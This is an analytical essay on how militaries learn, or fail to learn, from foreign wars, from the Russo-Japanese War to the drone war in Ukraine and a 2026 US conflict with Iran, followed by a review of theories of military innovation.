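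Infantry tactics are a more troubling example, because the British army had the right answer and lost it. In South Africa its soldiers had begun to spread out when they attacked, so that one burst of fire would hit fewer of them. Observers on both sides in Manchuria reported that the Japanese and Russians were doing the same. General Sir Montagu Gerard, who was with the Russians, wrote some of the best reports of the war, but he died during the campaign and the army never printed them. The army did print reports from other officers who had seen open formations, so the loss of Gerard's can't explain what followed. Conservatives at home argued that Japan had won through courage and by marching around the Russian flanks. Towle says their views gradually prevailed and British tactics grew more conservative as the war receded into the past.

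The Royal Navy used its reports just as selectively and got a better result. Captain William Pakenham watched a naval battle in August 1904 from the Japanese flagship. He reported that ships would now fight at very long range and claimed that shooting improved once each gun crew aimed independently. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who was planning the battleship Dreadnought, accepted the first point but rejected the second and installed central control of the guns. He also rejected Mahan's argument that the battle of Tsushima showed that speed was unimportant. Towle judges that Fisher was right to reject both claims, since all effective naval gunnery in the First World War was under central control.

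Fisher and the cavalrymen both picked the evidence that suited them, so we cannot use that to tell good learning from bad. One difference may be that a navy can test its ideas about gunnery by firing at targets in peacetime, but no exercise shows how many attackers a machine gun would have killed.

The best-known charge against the European armies is that they saw frontal attacks fail and decided to make more of them. There is certainly evidence of enthusiasm for attack. Hamilton, watching Japanese schoolchildren march to see off the soldiers, imagined them as the "world-renowned, invincible armies of 1920". He warned that Britain, with its unmilitary schools and paid soldiers, was "marching straight in the footsteps of China". Wenger argues in *Lessons Not Learned* that observers on both sides failed to draw the necessary conclusions. Another article from the Bundesheer, the Austrian army,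 says that Japan's success against a potentially superior enemy impressed European commanders so much that they made a cult of the offensive.

Citino calls the idea that the generals failed to note the war's lessons "laughable". In his account, staff officers studied the reports in great detail and knew about the firepower and the losses. But the side that attacked, kept attacking and tolerated its casualties had won every major battle, so he argues that an intelligent officer in 1910 would resolve to be equally determined. *The 'Cult of the Offensive' Revisited* (2002) also finds a compelling military rationale for attacking. It argues that military thinkers wanted soldiers with enough resolve to use the new weapons under fire, and did not expect courage alone to defeat machine guns. Nordlund (2013) adds that the "lessons not learned" story began after 1918, with writers such as B. H. Liddell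 Hart and J. F. C. Fuller, who knew what had happened next.

This defence answers the charge of blindness, but the inference was still weak. Japan did almost all the attacking, so the war could not show how an army would have done by defending and counterattacking. Citino's own account also suggests that the frontal charges deserved less credit than they got. At Nanshan, the only Japanese division to make progress had gunboats supporting it from the bay. At Port Arthur, 11-inch howitzers supported the last assault. At Liaoyang and Mukden, frontal attacks held the Russians in place, and they retreated when Japanese troops threatened to get behind them. Even the conservatives in London credited the turning movements. But from late 1914 the Western Front ran from Switzerland to the sea, so there was no open flank to go round.

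The observers also did not know how close Japan had come to exhaustion. Stewart Lone, the other contributor to *Aspects of the Russo-Japanese War*, writes that the army chief of staff, Yamagata Aritomo, recognised after Mukden that Japan lacked the military strength to continue. Lone suggests that Japanese officers may have been so secretive because they were hiding weakness and uncertainty. Foreigners who credited Japan's victory to limitless willpower therefore lacked some of the most relevant evidence.

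The European armies were probably not guilty of neglect in relying on the attack in general. A country that meant to take or recover territory had to attack somehow, and nobody had a proven alternative. The case against the British army on open formations is much stronger, because the remedy required few resources and its own soldiers had already used it. There the chain got through four steps and broke at retention. On cavalry it broke at interpretation. For the Royal Navy the chain held at every step, and the fleet entered the First World War with fast ships and centrally controlled guns.

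### The Spanish Civil War, 1936–39

In the Spanish Civil War, Germany and Italy sent troops and aircraft to the Nationalist rebels, and the Soviet Union armed the left-leaning Republic. Three countries that would later fight in the Second World War were therefore trying out their equipment in Spain.

The United States sent no special commission but was well placed to watch. Its attaché, Colonel Stephen Fuqua, had been in Spain since 1933. He had been a major general and the army's chief of infantry, and had accepted a lower rank to keep serving. Captain Townsend Griffiss joined him to study the air war. According to Griffiths, Fuqua had much better access to the Republican side than to the Nationalists, so he mostly saw German methods as they were used against the Republicans. Attachés in Germany, Italy and Russia collected what they could from their own contacts.

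Fuqua reported to the War Department's intelligence section every other week. Most of this material was restricted, and nobody published a single volume that drew it together. Griffiths concludes that it had only a limited effect on the army and its Air Corps.

Yang's example of a missed lesson is close air support, in which aircraft attack enemy troops to help soldiers on the ground. The Germans were developing it in Spain, but the Air Corps took little notice because it was mainly interested in strategic bombing, or attacks on an enemy's industry and cities far behind the front. Strategic bombing also gave airmen a mission of their own, and close air support would have tied them to the army's ground commanders. Self-interest and honest conviction both favored strategic bombing, so we can't tell from this case how much each mattered. American forces then had to work out close air support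 while fighting in North Africa in 1942 and 1943.

Some foreign officers drew the wrong lesson from the use of tanks in the Spanish Civil War. The tanks were light, and commanders often sent them forward in small groups that outran their infantry, so anti-tank guns destroyed many of them. Some observers, including Dmitry Pavlov, who had commanded Soviet tanks in Spain, concluded that large independent tank forces had no future. The Soviet Union broke up its tank corps in November 1939, partly on his advice. Within months German armoured divisions had overrun France, and the Soviet army began rebuilding large tank formations, a task it had not finished when Germany invaded in 1941. Pavlov had seen the fighting at first hand and his government acted quickly, but both should have asked whether the failures in Spain were due to the tanks themselves or to how commanders had used them.

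More reporting from Spain would not have corrected either mistake. The Air Corps needed someone outside it to insist that it respond to the evidence on close air support, and the Soviet army needed to test large tank forces with proper support before giving them up.

Griffiths gives two explanations for why the American effort achieved so little. In one place he says that nobody published a comprehensive report with recommendations, which would be a failure of interpretation. In another he says that the observers made clear recommendations but the army lacked the will to carry them out, which would be a failure of decision. For close air support, the first explanation seems closer to the truth, since the Air Corps never treated the German methods as relevant to its own work. The Soviets also failed at interpretation, but they then carried out their mistaken conclusion efficiently.

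### The Yom Kippur War, 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. DVIDS's *Active Defense gives way to AirLand Battle* explains why American officers cared so much about the war. The Arab armies used Soviet weapons and doctrine (a military's official account of how it intends to fight), and Israel used American ones. The US Army was recovering from Vietnam and turning back to Central Europe, where it expected to face a larger Soviet force, so the war looked like a preview of the one it was preparing for.

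The army also had people ready to use the information. That July it had set up a Training and Doctrine Command under General William DePuy to write manuals and train soldiers to follow them. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger sponsored a survey team, and General Creighton Abrams, the army's chief of staff, had DePuy's command send observers to Israel, Jordan and Egypt over several months. None saw the fighting, but Griffiths reports that the Israelis let them talk to commanders, walk the battlefields and examine wrecked equipment. Major General Donn Starry, who later succeeded DePuy, was one of the visitors.

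Starry came back with findings about combined arms (tanks, infantry and artillery working together) and the need for better coordination with aircraft. Others stressed how destructive the new weapons were and how much depended on the skill of their crews. In 1976 DePuy's command published a new edition of the army's main field manual, FM 100-5, *Operations*, which set out a doctrine called Active Defense. Commanders would work out where the enemy was making its main effort and shift units there from quieter sectors, and the concentrated firepower would wear the attackers down.

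How much of this came from the war is open to dispute. Isegoria's *Lessons from the Arab-Israeli War* reproduces a defence of the manual, written at the time, which says that the war was not its sole foundation. The main lesson the manual took from the war was the importance of weapons and the people operating them. The Israelis did not think Active Defense suited their situation. DePuy, like Fisher in 1904, already had strong views. *Deciding What Has to Be Done* (1988), an army study of how he produced the manual, follows his thinking about tactics from the Second World War through Vietnam before it reaches the October War.

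The US Army's 1976 manual preferred defence to attack and firepower to manoeuvre. Tovy, in *Manifestations of the Egyptian Army's Actions in the US Army's 1976 Edition*, points out that the Israelis had not fought this way in 1973. Even in large defensive battles, such as the one on the Golan Heights, they kept making local attacks. On 8 October they launched two multi-division counterattacks; the one in Sinai failed and the one on the Golan succeeded. That day's fighting could be used to support either attack or defence, and the American authors, who expected to be outnumbered in Germany, chose defence.

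Officers soon criticised the manual for leaving too little room for manoeuvre and initiative, and for treating the battle as a thin line when Soviet forces would arrive in successive waves. Army commanders became convinced that they could not defeat a Soviet attack by following it, and in 1979 the leadership decided to revise it. The new edition appeared in 1982 with a doctrine called AirLand Battle, under which the army and air force would strike the waves behind the front while ground units manoeuvred and counterattacked. It drew more from the evidence of 1973, including Starry's findings, than the earlier manual had.

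The first manual was thus partly a misreading, and the army corrected it within six years. As in Bowen's more hopeful calculation, a second attempt made up for a poor first one. Open argument helped the army make the correction. American officers had also argued for nearly ten years after 1905 about what a foreign war meant, but they had no official interpretation to argue against. DePuy gave officers one in 1976, and their objections became proposals for the next edition.

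The Marine Corps also changed its approach after seeing what guided weapons and anti-tank missiles had done to infantry and armour, according to a book review from Air University, the US Air Force's college system. It moved away from landings on defended beaches, which now seemed likely to cause too many losses, and towards a force that combined ground troops with its own aircraft.

The American response still had faults. According to Yang's account of Sterling, army observers returned with contradictory advice about tank units: some wanted more fighting strength relative to supply and repair, while others wanted less. The army divided its limited resources between both ideas for several years. It also found it easier to write Israeli attitudes to risk into a manual than to reproduce them in its own units, which had a different culture.

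The war's influence on the army's reforms is also uncertain. The army had created DePuy's command before the war began and was already shifting its focus from Vietnam to Europe, so some new doctrine would probably have followed anyway. The war gave the reformers recent evidence of how American equipment performed against Soviet equipment, which probably made their reforms faster and easier to defend. The army also didn't have to change its goals much to use this evidence, because it already wanted to get better at stopping Soviet tanks. The Air Corps in the 1930s, by contrast, had to question its main purpose before it could take close air support seriously. This difference fits the prediction from single-loop learning, although one pair of cases can't establish it.

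The army wrote AirLand Battle to counter a Soviet attack that never came. American forces used the doctrine in 1991 against Iraq, a much weaker opponent, and won the ground war in open desert in about a hundred hours. That result is consistent with good preparation, but it does not show whether the doctrine would have worked in Germany.

Even so, this is the clearest case of uptake in Sterling's book, and Yang treats it as an exception. All five steps succeeded, though interpretation took two attempts. The army retained the doctrine and fought with it 18 years after the war that had prompted the work. It did not retain the practice of sending observers, and Griffiths wrote in 2023 that the American military had not mounted another significant mission of this kind.

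## A current case: Western militaries and the drone war in Ukraine

Western militaries could learn what drones were doing in Ukraine without sending a mission there. By 2026 a Ukrainian non-profit system called OCHI had gathered two million hours of video from over 15,000 drone crews, according to the Lowy Institute, and Ukraine's ambassador to Australia had offered to share Ukrainian footage and data with allied governments. Yet reporters found in 2024 that the US Marine Corps had not interviewed any Ukrainian soldiers itself, and the US Navy could not describe how it was learning from the war.

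The Lowy Institute blames a lack of will. It is arguing for reform of the Australian forces, so its account needs checking against official records and news reports. These show that the United States did act on the lessons of Ukraine, but mostly after drones had begun to threaten its allies or kill its own troops.

### What the wars showed, 2020–2025

In its 2020 war with Armenia over the Nagorno-Karabakh region, Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to find and destroy air defences, including Russian-made S-300 missile systems. FPRI (2026), an American foreign-policy think tank, calls the videos of these strikes "more revelatory than innovative", since Israel and later the United States had used drones to spot air defences for decades. Data links and high-definition video were newer, and made it easier to pass targets to other weapons and to show the world the results.

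Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led both sides to use drones on a far larger scale. Small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through goggles, attack soldiers and vehicles near the front. Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, according to *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews (Molloy, 2026). Russia also launches 3,000 to 5,000 long-range attack drones a month at Ukraine. Many are Shaheds, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself.

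Ukraine countered the Shahed with interceptor drones, small, fast aircraft that pilots fly into incoming Shaheds. The Lowy Institute dates their use at scale to late 2024. Merops, an American interceptor system, arrived earlier. *Project Eagle's Merops C-UAS used in Ukraine for over 18 months* (Rozouvan, 2025) cites a NATO official who said that Ukraine had been using Merops for more than a year and a half by the time American troops trained with it in November 2025.

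In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airbases deep inside Russia with small drones it had smuggled into the country in civilian trucks. After this and the 2023 attack on the A-50, no air force could assume that distance from the front would protect its parked aircraft.

Ukraine also warned the White House directly. Axios' *U.S. dismissed Ukraine deal for anti-Iran drone tech last year* (2026) describes a meeting on 18 August 2025 at which President Volodymyr Zelensky offered interceptor drones to President Trump. The Ukrainians' slides included a map of the Middle East, a warning that Iran was improving the Shahed drone, and a plan for "drone combat hubs" in Turkey, Jordan and the Gulf states. Ukraine wanted American investment in return, because it could afford to run its drone industry at only half capacity. A Ukrainian official said that Trump asked his team to work on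 the idea and that they did nothing. An American official who had seen the slides recalled, "We figured it was Zelensky being Zelensky." Turner lists this disregard for outsiders' complaints among the reasons people miss warnings.

### The war with Iran and the loss of the E-3

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded with missiles and Shahed drones. A drone killed six American service members in Kuwait in the opening hours. On 5 March Zelensky announced that Washington had asked for help against Shaheds (Soufi Burridge and Pshemyskiy, 2026, *US, Gulf states requesting Ukrainian interceptors to down Iranian drones*). His statement is better evidence than an earlier Financial Times report of talks about buying interceptors, which, according to DW, relied on one unnamed Ukrainian industry source.

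The Lowy Institute calls this the first reported Pentagon inquiry about buying Ukrainian interceptors and says it came more than 18 months after they had proved effective. By the Institute's dates, late 2024 to March 2026, the gap was 15 to 17 months. Kullab and Arhirova (2026), in *U.S. and Gulf states have made repeated requests for Ukraine’s interceptor drones*, report that Kyiv had banned weapons exports after the invasion. The Pentagon therefore could not simply have placed an order, although the August offer was a chance to negotiate one.

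Prince Sultan Air Base, near Riyadh in Saudi Arabia, was a major base for American aircraft in the war. On 13 March an Iranian strike damaged five refuelling tankers there, according to Military Times (2026). On 27 March Iran attacked the base again with missiles and drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Key E-3 AWACS Damaged in Iranian Attack on Saudi Air Base* reported that the attack injured more than ten service members, two of them seriously, and damaged aircraft including an E-3 Sentry. CNN matched photographs posted on Facebook to the base, and *Destruction of vital US radar aircraft* (Lendon, Yee and Bordeaux) describes the E-3 with its tail broken off and its radar dome lying on the ground.

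Judging by the photographs, the aircraft will not fly again, but official accounts are more cautious. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, declined to comment. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the aircraft as damaged and notes a later report of "a direct hit".

An E-3 costs more than $500 million in today's money, according to Defense One (2026). The article cites an aviation tracker's estimate that the air force had 15 left, with perhaps 11 fit to fly. The air force had tried to cancel the E-7, the aircraft meant to replace the E-3, until Congress objected.

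The charge of neglect rests partly on evidence available beforehand. The strike on the tankers two weeks earlier had shown that Iran could hit parked aircraft at this base. Rogoway also cites prewar reports of air force generals playing down calls for more hardened shelters in the Pacific, and a base modernisation plan that omitted new shelters.

The E-3 would have been harder to protect on the ground than a fighter. It is a modified Boeing 707 airliner with a wingspan of 44 metres, far too big for a standard Cold War fighter shelter. The air force could have built larger shelters, or kept the aircraft further from Iran and accepted that they would spend more of each flight in transit. If an E-3 had a 5% chance of being hit on the ground during the war, removing that risk would have been worth up to $25 million per aircraft, and more given how few remained. The chance was presumably higher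 after 13 March.

It remains unclear whether a drone or a ballistic missile hit the E-3. If it was a missile, Ukrainian interceptor drones could not have saved it. The loss is therefore stronger evidence for the lesson about parked aircraft, which the air force had known for years, than for the lesson about cheap interceptors.

The air force has not solved the problem of parked aircraft. The Congressional Research Service counts 81 aircraft lost or damaged in the war by October. At least 15 were on the ground at a base when Iran struck, though many of the others were not parked, including three fighters destroyed by friendly fire. Nine of the 15 were hit at a base in Jordan in September, six months after the E-3, but eight of those were only lightly damaged. According to Rogoway, the Pentagon began looking into hardened facilities at Al Udeid in Qatar, its largest base in the region, only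 after Iran had attacked it repeatedly.

### The cost of destroying a drone

To find the cost of destroying one drone, divide the price of a shot by its chance of success. The Lowy Institute prices a Ukrainian interceptor at $1,000 to $5,000 and puts the average interception rate above 90% by March 2026, up from about 70% in late 2024. At 90%:

$1,000 / 0.9 ≈ $1,100, and $5,000 / 0.9 ≈ $5,600

A Shahed drone costs Russia as little as $35,000, while a Patriot missile costs over $3 million. At those prices, a defender who uses Patriots spends about 86 times as much as the attacker. If the defender uses interceptor drones instead, the attacker spends between 6 and 32 times as much as the defender. Even if a Patriot never missed, it would cost at least 540 times as much per drone destroyed as an interceptor drone.

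Other sources give quite different prices, but the Patriot remains the more expensive way to destroy a Shahed at all of them. Euromaidan Press' *US and Qatar want Ukraine's Shahed killers* puts one recent type of Patriot missile at $3.8 million, while European Pravda's *US and Gulf countries in talks over purchase of Ukrainian Shahed interceptors* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives a price of more than $13.5 million. A Merops interceptor costs about $15,000, according to Army Times (2026), or about $17,000 per drone destroyed if it also succeeds 90% of the time. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said in an interview cited by The War Zone (2026) that larger orders might cut the price to between $3,000 and $5,000.

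But the price of the shot is only part of the cost, because interceptor drones also need radars, launchers and trained pilots, and connecting them to radar takes time. Suppose a base spends $20 million a year on all this. The overhead is $20,000 per drone destroyed if it destroys 1,000 a year, but $2 million if it destroys ten, which makes each interception nearly as expensive as a Patriot. Ukraine faces thousands of attacks a month, so it gets much better value from its radars and crews than a quiet base in the Gulf would.

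Drones that get through also add to the cost. At a 90% success rate, ten drones in a raid of 100 get through. If each does $500,000 of damage, that averages $50,000 per drone in the raid, at least ten times the price of an interceptor. Sending a second interceptor after each of the ten would reduce that number to one, unless both attempts failed for the same reason, such as fog or jamming. The success rate is also uncertain, because the Lowy Institute does not specify whether it covers every drone Russia launches or only those that interceptors pursued.

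A commander may still be right to fire a Patriot at a Shahed. If the Shahed is heading for a $500 million aircraft, a $3 million missile is worth firing whenever it lowers the chance of losing the aircraft by more than 0.6 percentage points. Any mistake was made by whoever left the commander without a cheaper weapon.

The number of missiles may matter more than their price. POGO, an American watchdog that tracked spending on munitions in the Iran war, found that concern about the cost of defensive missiles soon widened to include whether stocks would run out. Patriots can stop ballistic missiles, but interceptor drones cannot. Ukraine probably had more experience with interceptor drones than any other country, yet in July 2026 Zelensky told Axios (2026) that he had asked Trump for an emergency supply of Patriots. Ukraine had almost run out and could not stop ballistic missile attacks on Kyiv.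 So the best reason to buy interceptor drones is that shooting down Shaheds with them may save Patriots for ballistic missiles, which no cheaper weapon can stop.

### What changed, and when

Western militaries had begun to respond to the drone threat by late 2025, so the Lowy Institute overstates the delay when it says that Western institutions "observed, were briefed, and did not act" until March 2026. About 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025. By November the United States had sent Merops counter-drone equipment to Poland and Romania (Notes from Poland, 2025), and soldiers from all three countries demonstrated a new counter-drone system together that month (Watkins, 2025).

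But the United States did not announce plans to send Merops to the Middle East until 6 March 2026, a week into the war. After that it moved fast. Driscoll told Congress that the army bought 13,000 interceptors within about eight days of the war's start. A defence official told Janes that more than 20 Merops systems were operating in the region within two weeks of Iran's first counter-strikes. At $15,000 each, the 13,000 interceptors would cost $195 million, about as much as 65 Patriot missiles.

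Ukraine had used Merops for more than 18 months before American soldiers trained with it in Poland, where it was deployed about two months after the Russian incursion. Once drones were killing Americans, the army placed a large order in about a week, shortening a process that had taken years and involved several agencies. The technology was therefore available well before the army was ready to buy it at scale. Merops was also an American system, so Kyiv's export ban does not explain the delay. The United States and Israel had started the war in which those Americans were killed, so they had more control over its timing than most countries that drones have attacked.

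The White House rejects this criticism and told Axios that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the armed forces had planned for every possible Iranian response. American officials also reported shooting down the overwhelming majority of Iran's missiles and drones. By 10 March seven Americans had died, compared with an initial estimate of 40 for the opening of the war. These figures suggest that the existing defences worked fairly well. But one official who praised them also conceded that Ukrainian drones would have helped if they had arrived sooner.

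It is too early to call any of this lasting change. The Lowy Institute reports that Congress required the armed forces to report regularly on how they identify, share and apply lessons from Ukraine. However, it cites the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2025, and the House of Representatives would also have had to agree to the provision for it to become law. Even as law, the requirement would not make the forces apply any lessons. In 2026, more than four years after the invasion, the US Army announced that it would redevelop all its doctrine for using drones. NATO has started a Layered Counter-UAS Initiative (LCI-X) in response to the Russian incursions of 2025.

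The future of Merops may be a better test. *G‑TEAD Delivers Rapid Counter‑Drone Capability to NATO’s Eastern Flank* (Hepburn, 2026), an official army account, calls it a candidate to become a "program of record", a programme with its own regular place in the budget. Someone has to cancel a program of record to end it, whereas an emergency purchase can run out without anyone deciding to stop. In June 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General was examining whether the services' counter-drone systems could work together (*Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS)*, 2026).

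Australia has done less. The Lowy Institute finds few dedicated drone units there and no counter-drone units at any useful scale. Australian soldiers who train Ukrainian recruits in Britain learn about drones from the recruits, but the Australian army has no systematic way to pass on what they learn.

### Eight obstacles between a decision and a working drone

Steckler (2026), a former army aviation officer, explains in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* why a leader who is willing to act may still not get results. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the study in August 2026. The study is about autonomous drones, which must operate more independently than most interceptors, but many of the obstacles it describes apply to any new weapon.

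| Obstacle | Example from Steckler |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition models that fit on small devices do about 30% worse than laboratory versions |
| Cultural inertia | In 2016 the head of army aviation training warned that more drones would take money from manned aircraft |
| Bureaucratic processes | One office managed the purchase of the Switchblade drone and another managed its warhead |
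| Political obstacles | For over a decade, Congress has blocked the air force from retiring an old surveillance drone |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer says building drones in America costs 100 times as much, because weapons may not use Chinese parts |
| Testing and evaluation | An unmanned helicopter flew a year after the contract, and the navy needed six more years to clear it for use |
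| Integration | During fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain put off installing AI software because of doubts about using it in combat |
| Oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

Most of these obstacles arise after somebody has decided to change. In 2023 Pentagon leaders, who had understood the lesson from Ukraine, launched Replicator, a plan to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the August 2025 deadline, the programme had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine.

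The army had also ignored its own experience. In Iraq in 2006 it paired Apache attack helicopters with drones, and the brigade's commander said this raised mission success from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone that was slow to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war. The army kept the programme going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and published papers praising the pairing even after announcing that the programme would end. In 2021 Steckler's squadron won an award as the top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the programme.

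Steckler concludes that the army is slow to adopt new methods and slow to abandon those that fail. In the Shadow case, the crews knew what was wrong, but the army promoted people who reported success and gave junior leaders no good way to report failure. This fits the theory that organisations filter bad news before it reaches the top.

None of this is unique to the West. Ukrainian leaders at first resisted FPV drones, and later drones guided by fibre-optic cable, because the drones seemed too crude. The leaders gave way because front-line troops needed the drones to avoid losing more ground. The Pentagon can also move quickly. In summer 2025, SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract to make LUCAS, an attack drone copied from the Shahed. American forces were using it in combat less than a year later.

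### Reasons for caution

Some of the slowness was sensible. Ukraine is a land war with a long, nearly static front, and an army that expects to fight across the Pacific has reason to doubt that small battlefield drones will matter as much there. Australia's 2024 defence strategy largely ignored the war, and the Lowy Institute notes that some Western militaries think the war's lessons are too specific to apply elsewhere. But this objection has little force in the Gulf, where Iran was using the same family of drone that Ukraine had been shooting down. The Ukrainians had also named the region in their slides.

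Drone technology also dates quickly. In 2023, according to Molloy, operators controlled most FPV drones on two main radio bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were using frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and some drones trailed a fibre-optic cable that no jammer can affect. If a government had spent heavily on jammers for the two bands in 2023, they would have been nearly useless two years later. This is a good reason not to buy large stocks early, but it does not justify waiting. A military can buy small batches, test them against current Russian methods and pay for factories that can change their designs. Ukraine has cut its testing and approval time from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and stops using cheap drones that fail.

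Rushing weapons into service also carries risks. Steckler recalls that the rushed M-16 rifle often failed marines in Vietnam, and he wants the Pentagon to keep its testing but modernise it. Instead, the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74% in May 2025.

The drone war also arguably suits NATO. An attacker has to move across open ground where drones can see and hit it, while a defender can stay under cover, so drones make territory harder to seize. NATO's main purpose is to stop Russia from seizing territory. It also has a much larger population and economy than Russia, so it should do better in a war of attrition. On this view, Western armies could safely be slow to adopt drones because drones had already made their main task easier.

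The argument is reasonable for small battlefield drones, though the evidence is mixed. Ukraine advanced into Russia's Kursk region in 2024 despite massed drones on both sides. Early in 2026, a Ukrainian commander described a two-battalion attack that began with 200 to 300 drones and broke 10 to 12 kilometres into Russian lines. Long-range drones pose a different problem, because NATO counts on its air forces to make up for weaknesses on the ground, and aircraft spend most of their time parked. Spiderweb and the strikes on Prince Sultan both hit airbases, so NATO has more reason than most to worry about such attacks.

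The army was slow to buy interceptors but did eventually buy them in large numbers, so this looks like a harmful delay. The Pentagon's record on parked aircraft is closer to neglect. Ukraine and Russia had shown the danger more than once, and changing radio frequencies would not make a parked radar aircraft any less vulnerable, yet the Pentagon had taken only small steps to protect its own.

### Whether adversaries learn faster

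The Lowy Institute claims that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have built a shared market in military knowledge, so that when one learns something, the others can learn it too. Some of this is plainly true. Russia bought Shahed drones from Iran, copied them and now builds them in huge numbers. Rogoway thinks Russia was probably giving Iran satellite images during the 2026 war.

But sharing a weapon or a photograph is easier than changing how an air force behaves. Russia failed to learn from the February 2023 attack on its own A-50, and its bombers were still in the open when Spiderweb struck more than two years later. Iran had more than five years after Nagorno-Karabakh to prepare for drones that hunt air defences, yet according to FPRI, American and Israeli drones hunted Iran's in 2026. Iran may have understood the danger and had no way to counter it, but Western militaries could offer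 the same excuse.

Copying also goes both ways, as LUCAS shows, and several of the fastest learners in the Lowy Institute's own account are on the Western side. Ukrainian drone units often update their software daily, and Israel sped up its use of military AI after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Palantir, an American company, improved its targeting software more than 50 times in the first ten months of supporting Ukraine. Most of the fast learners were fighting, or working directly with people who were. That explains the differences in learning speed at least as well as the type of government does.

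China would be a fairer comparison for the United States, since both have mostly watched the war in Ukraine from outside. Rogoway writes that America's most capable adversaries are spending large sums to protect aircraft on the ground, while American improvements in the Pacific have been "nearly non-existent". If those adversaries include China, then China is ahead on the lesson that the US Air Force was slowest to accept. But China has had reason to fear American long-range weapons since well before 2022, so the war in Ukraine may have had little influence on its decision to build shelters.

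People outside China also can't see most of its failures. Someone gave Axios the slides from the August 2025 meeting within ten days of the start of the war with Iran. A Chinese official who had turned down a similar offer would be unlikely to tell a reporter.

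## Comparative studies: which features of a military predicted change

Since the 1980s, political scientists and historians have compared militaries to learn why some change and others don't. Most of them study innovation, which *Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999) defines as new ways of fighting or of using technology. Innovation differs from uptake because a military can innovate without a warning, and it can act on a warning without innovating, as when an air force builds shelters for its aircraft. But both require someone to choose and fund a change and the organisation to sustain it, so similar features might predict both.

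### Civilians, generals and promotion

The political scientist Barry Posen expects armies to resist change, because officers value steady budgets and familiar routines and a new doctrine threatens both. According to the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Posen later argued that militaries adopt doctrines to reduce uncertainty, including uncertainty about interference from civilian officials. On this view, an army changes when politicians alarmed by a foreign threat force it to. Politicians rarely know enough to design a doctrine, so they rely on "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas who will work with outsiders.

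Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) tests explanations of military change on Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. The Royal Air Force (RAF) had prioritized bombers, but in the late 1930s ministers made it spend more on fighters, which then won the Battle of Britain.

In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen gives a different account of the same case, in which ministers sped up a change that was already under way. Before they intervened in 1937, the RAF had worked out how to pass on warnings of a raid and direct fighters towards it, so it could use radar as soon as radar worked. Rosen also describes how civilian pressure failed when President Kennedy pushed the US Army to prepare for guerrilla wars. The army complied on paper but changed little.

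Rosen thinks Kennedy failed because politicians do not control promotion. In Rosen's theory, respected senior officers conclude that the world has changed. They develop a "theory of victory", an account of how the next war will be won, and turn it into tasks that people can practise. Then they ensure that officers who are good at those tasks can reach high rank. Admiral William Moffett did this for American naval aviators. The Royal Navy also had aircraft carriers but offered its aviators no such route, and it fell behind. Rosen's cases include failures like this one, which could have contradicted the theory.

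Rosen expects major innovation mostly in peacetime, because promoting a generation of officers takes decades. Ukraine is the strongest counterexample. In February 2024, two years into the full-scale war, it made unmanned systems a separate branch of its armed forces. Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), by the Ukrainian colonel Mykyta Zhuiko, traces many of the methods to small units and volunteers, whose successes attracted money and official support. Zhuiko concludes that the limits Rosen described on the speed of change belonged to an earlier era. Still, a separate branch gives drone officers their own commands to be promoted into, much like what Rosen would have advised. Ukraine contradicts his theory more on how quickly change can happen and where it starts than on what makes it last.

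Isaacson and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested both theories on three other militaries: Israel's from 1948 to 1982, North Vietnam's from 1965 to 1970, and Paraguay's in the Chaco War against Bolivia from 1932 to 1935. All three had career paths open to reformers and senior champions of new methods. Israel and Paraguay innovated without civilian intervention. In North Vietnam, the civilian and military leaders overlapped too much to tell whether civilians had intervened.

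This is only limited support for Rosen, because all three militaries innovated successfully. If most armies have a few senior champions, even those that never change, a study of successes will usually find champions whether or not they cause change. Isaacson and colleagues acknowledge that three successes cannot fully test their framework and suggest studying failures too.

### Culture and honest study

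Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) examines why armies respond differently to the same decision by civilians, using France and Britain in the period Posen studied. France cut compulsory military service from three years to eighteen months in 1923 and to one year in 1928. French officers believed that men with so little training could not carry out an ambitious attack, so they adopted a defensive doctrine. Kier argues that the shorter term did not make this choice inevitable, because officers with different beliefs might have found a way to attack with the same men.

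A shortage of men is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. France went back to two years of service in 1935, but so few boys had been born during the First World War that each year's intake was little more than half its expected size. An army short of men has good reason to defend, whatever its officers believe. Porch also objects, in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, that France and Britain lost in 1940 because they carried out their doctrines badly, not because of the doctrines themselves. If so, Kier may be right about where the French doctrine came from but wrong about how much it mattered.

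Isaacson and colleagues left culture out of their tests because they thought it predicted little. Once we know what a decision was, we can usually find a belief that explains it. Culture still came to dominate the field, according to Griffin's *Military Innovation Studies* (2017). One reason was that Western militaries, worried about their performance in Iraq and Afghanistan, gave researchers unusual access. Much of the recent evidence therefore comes from militaries that were already willing to examine themselves.

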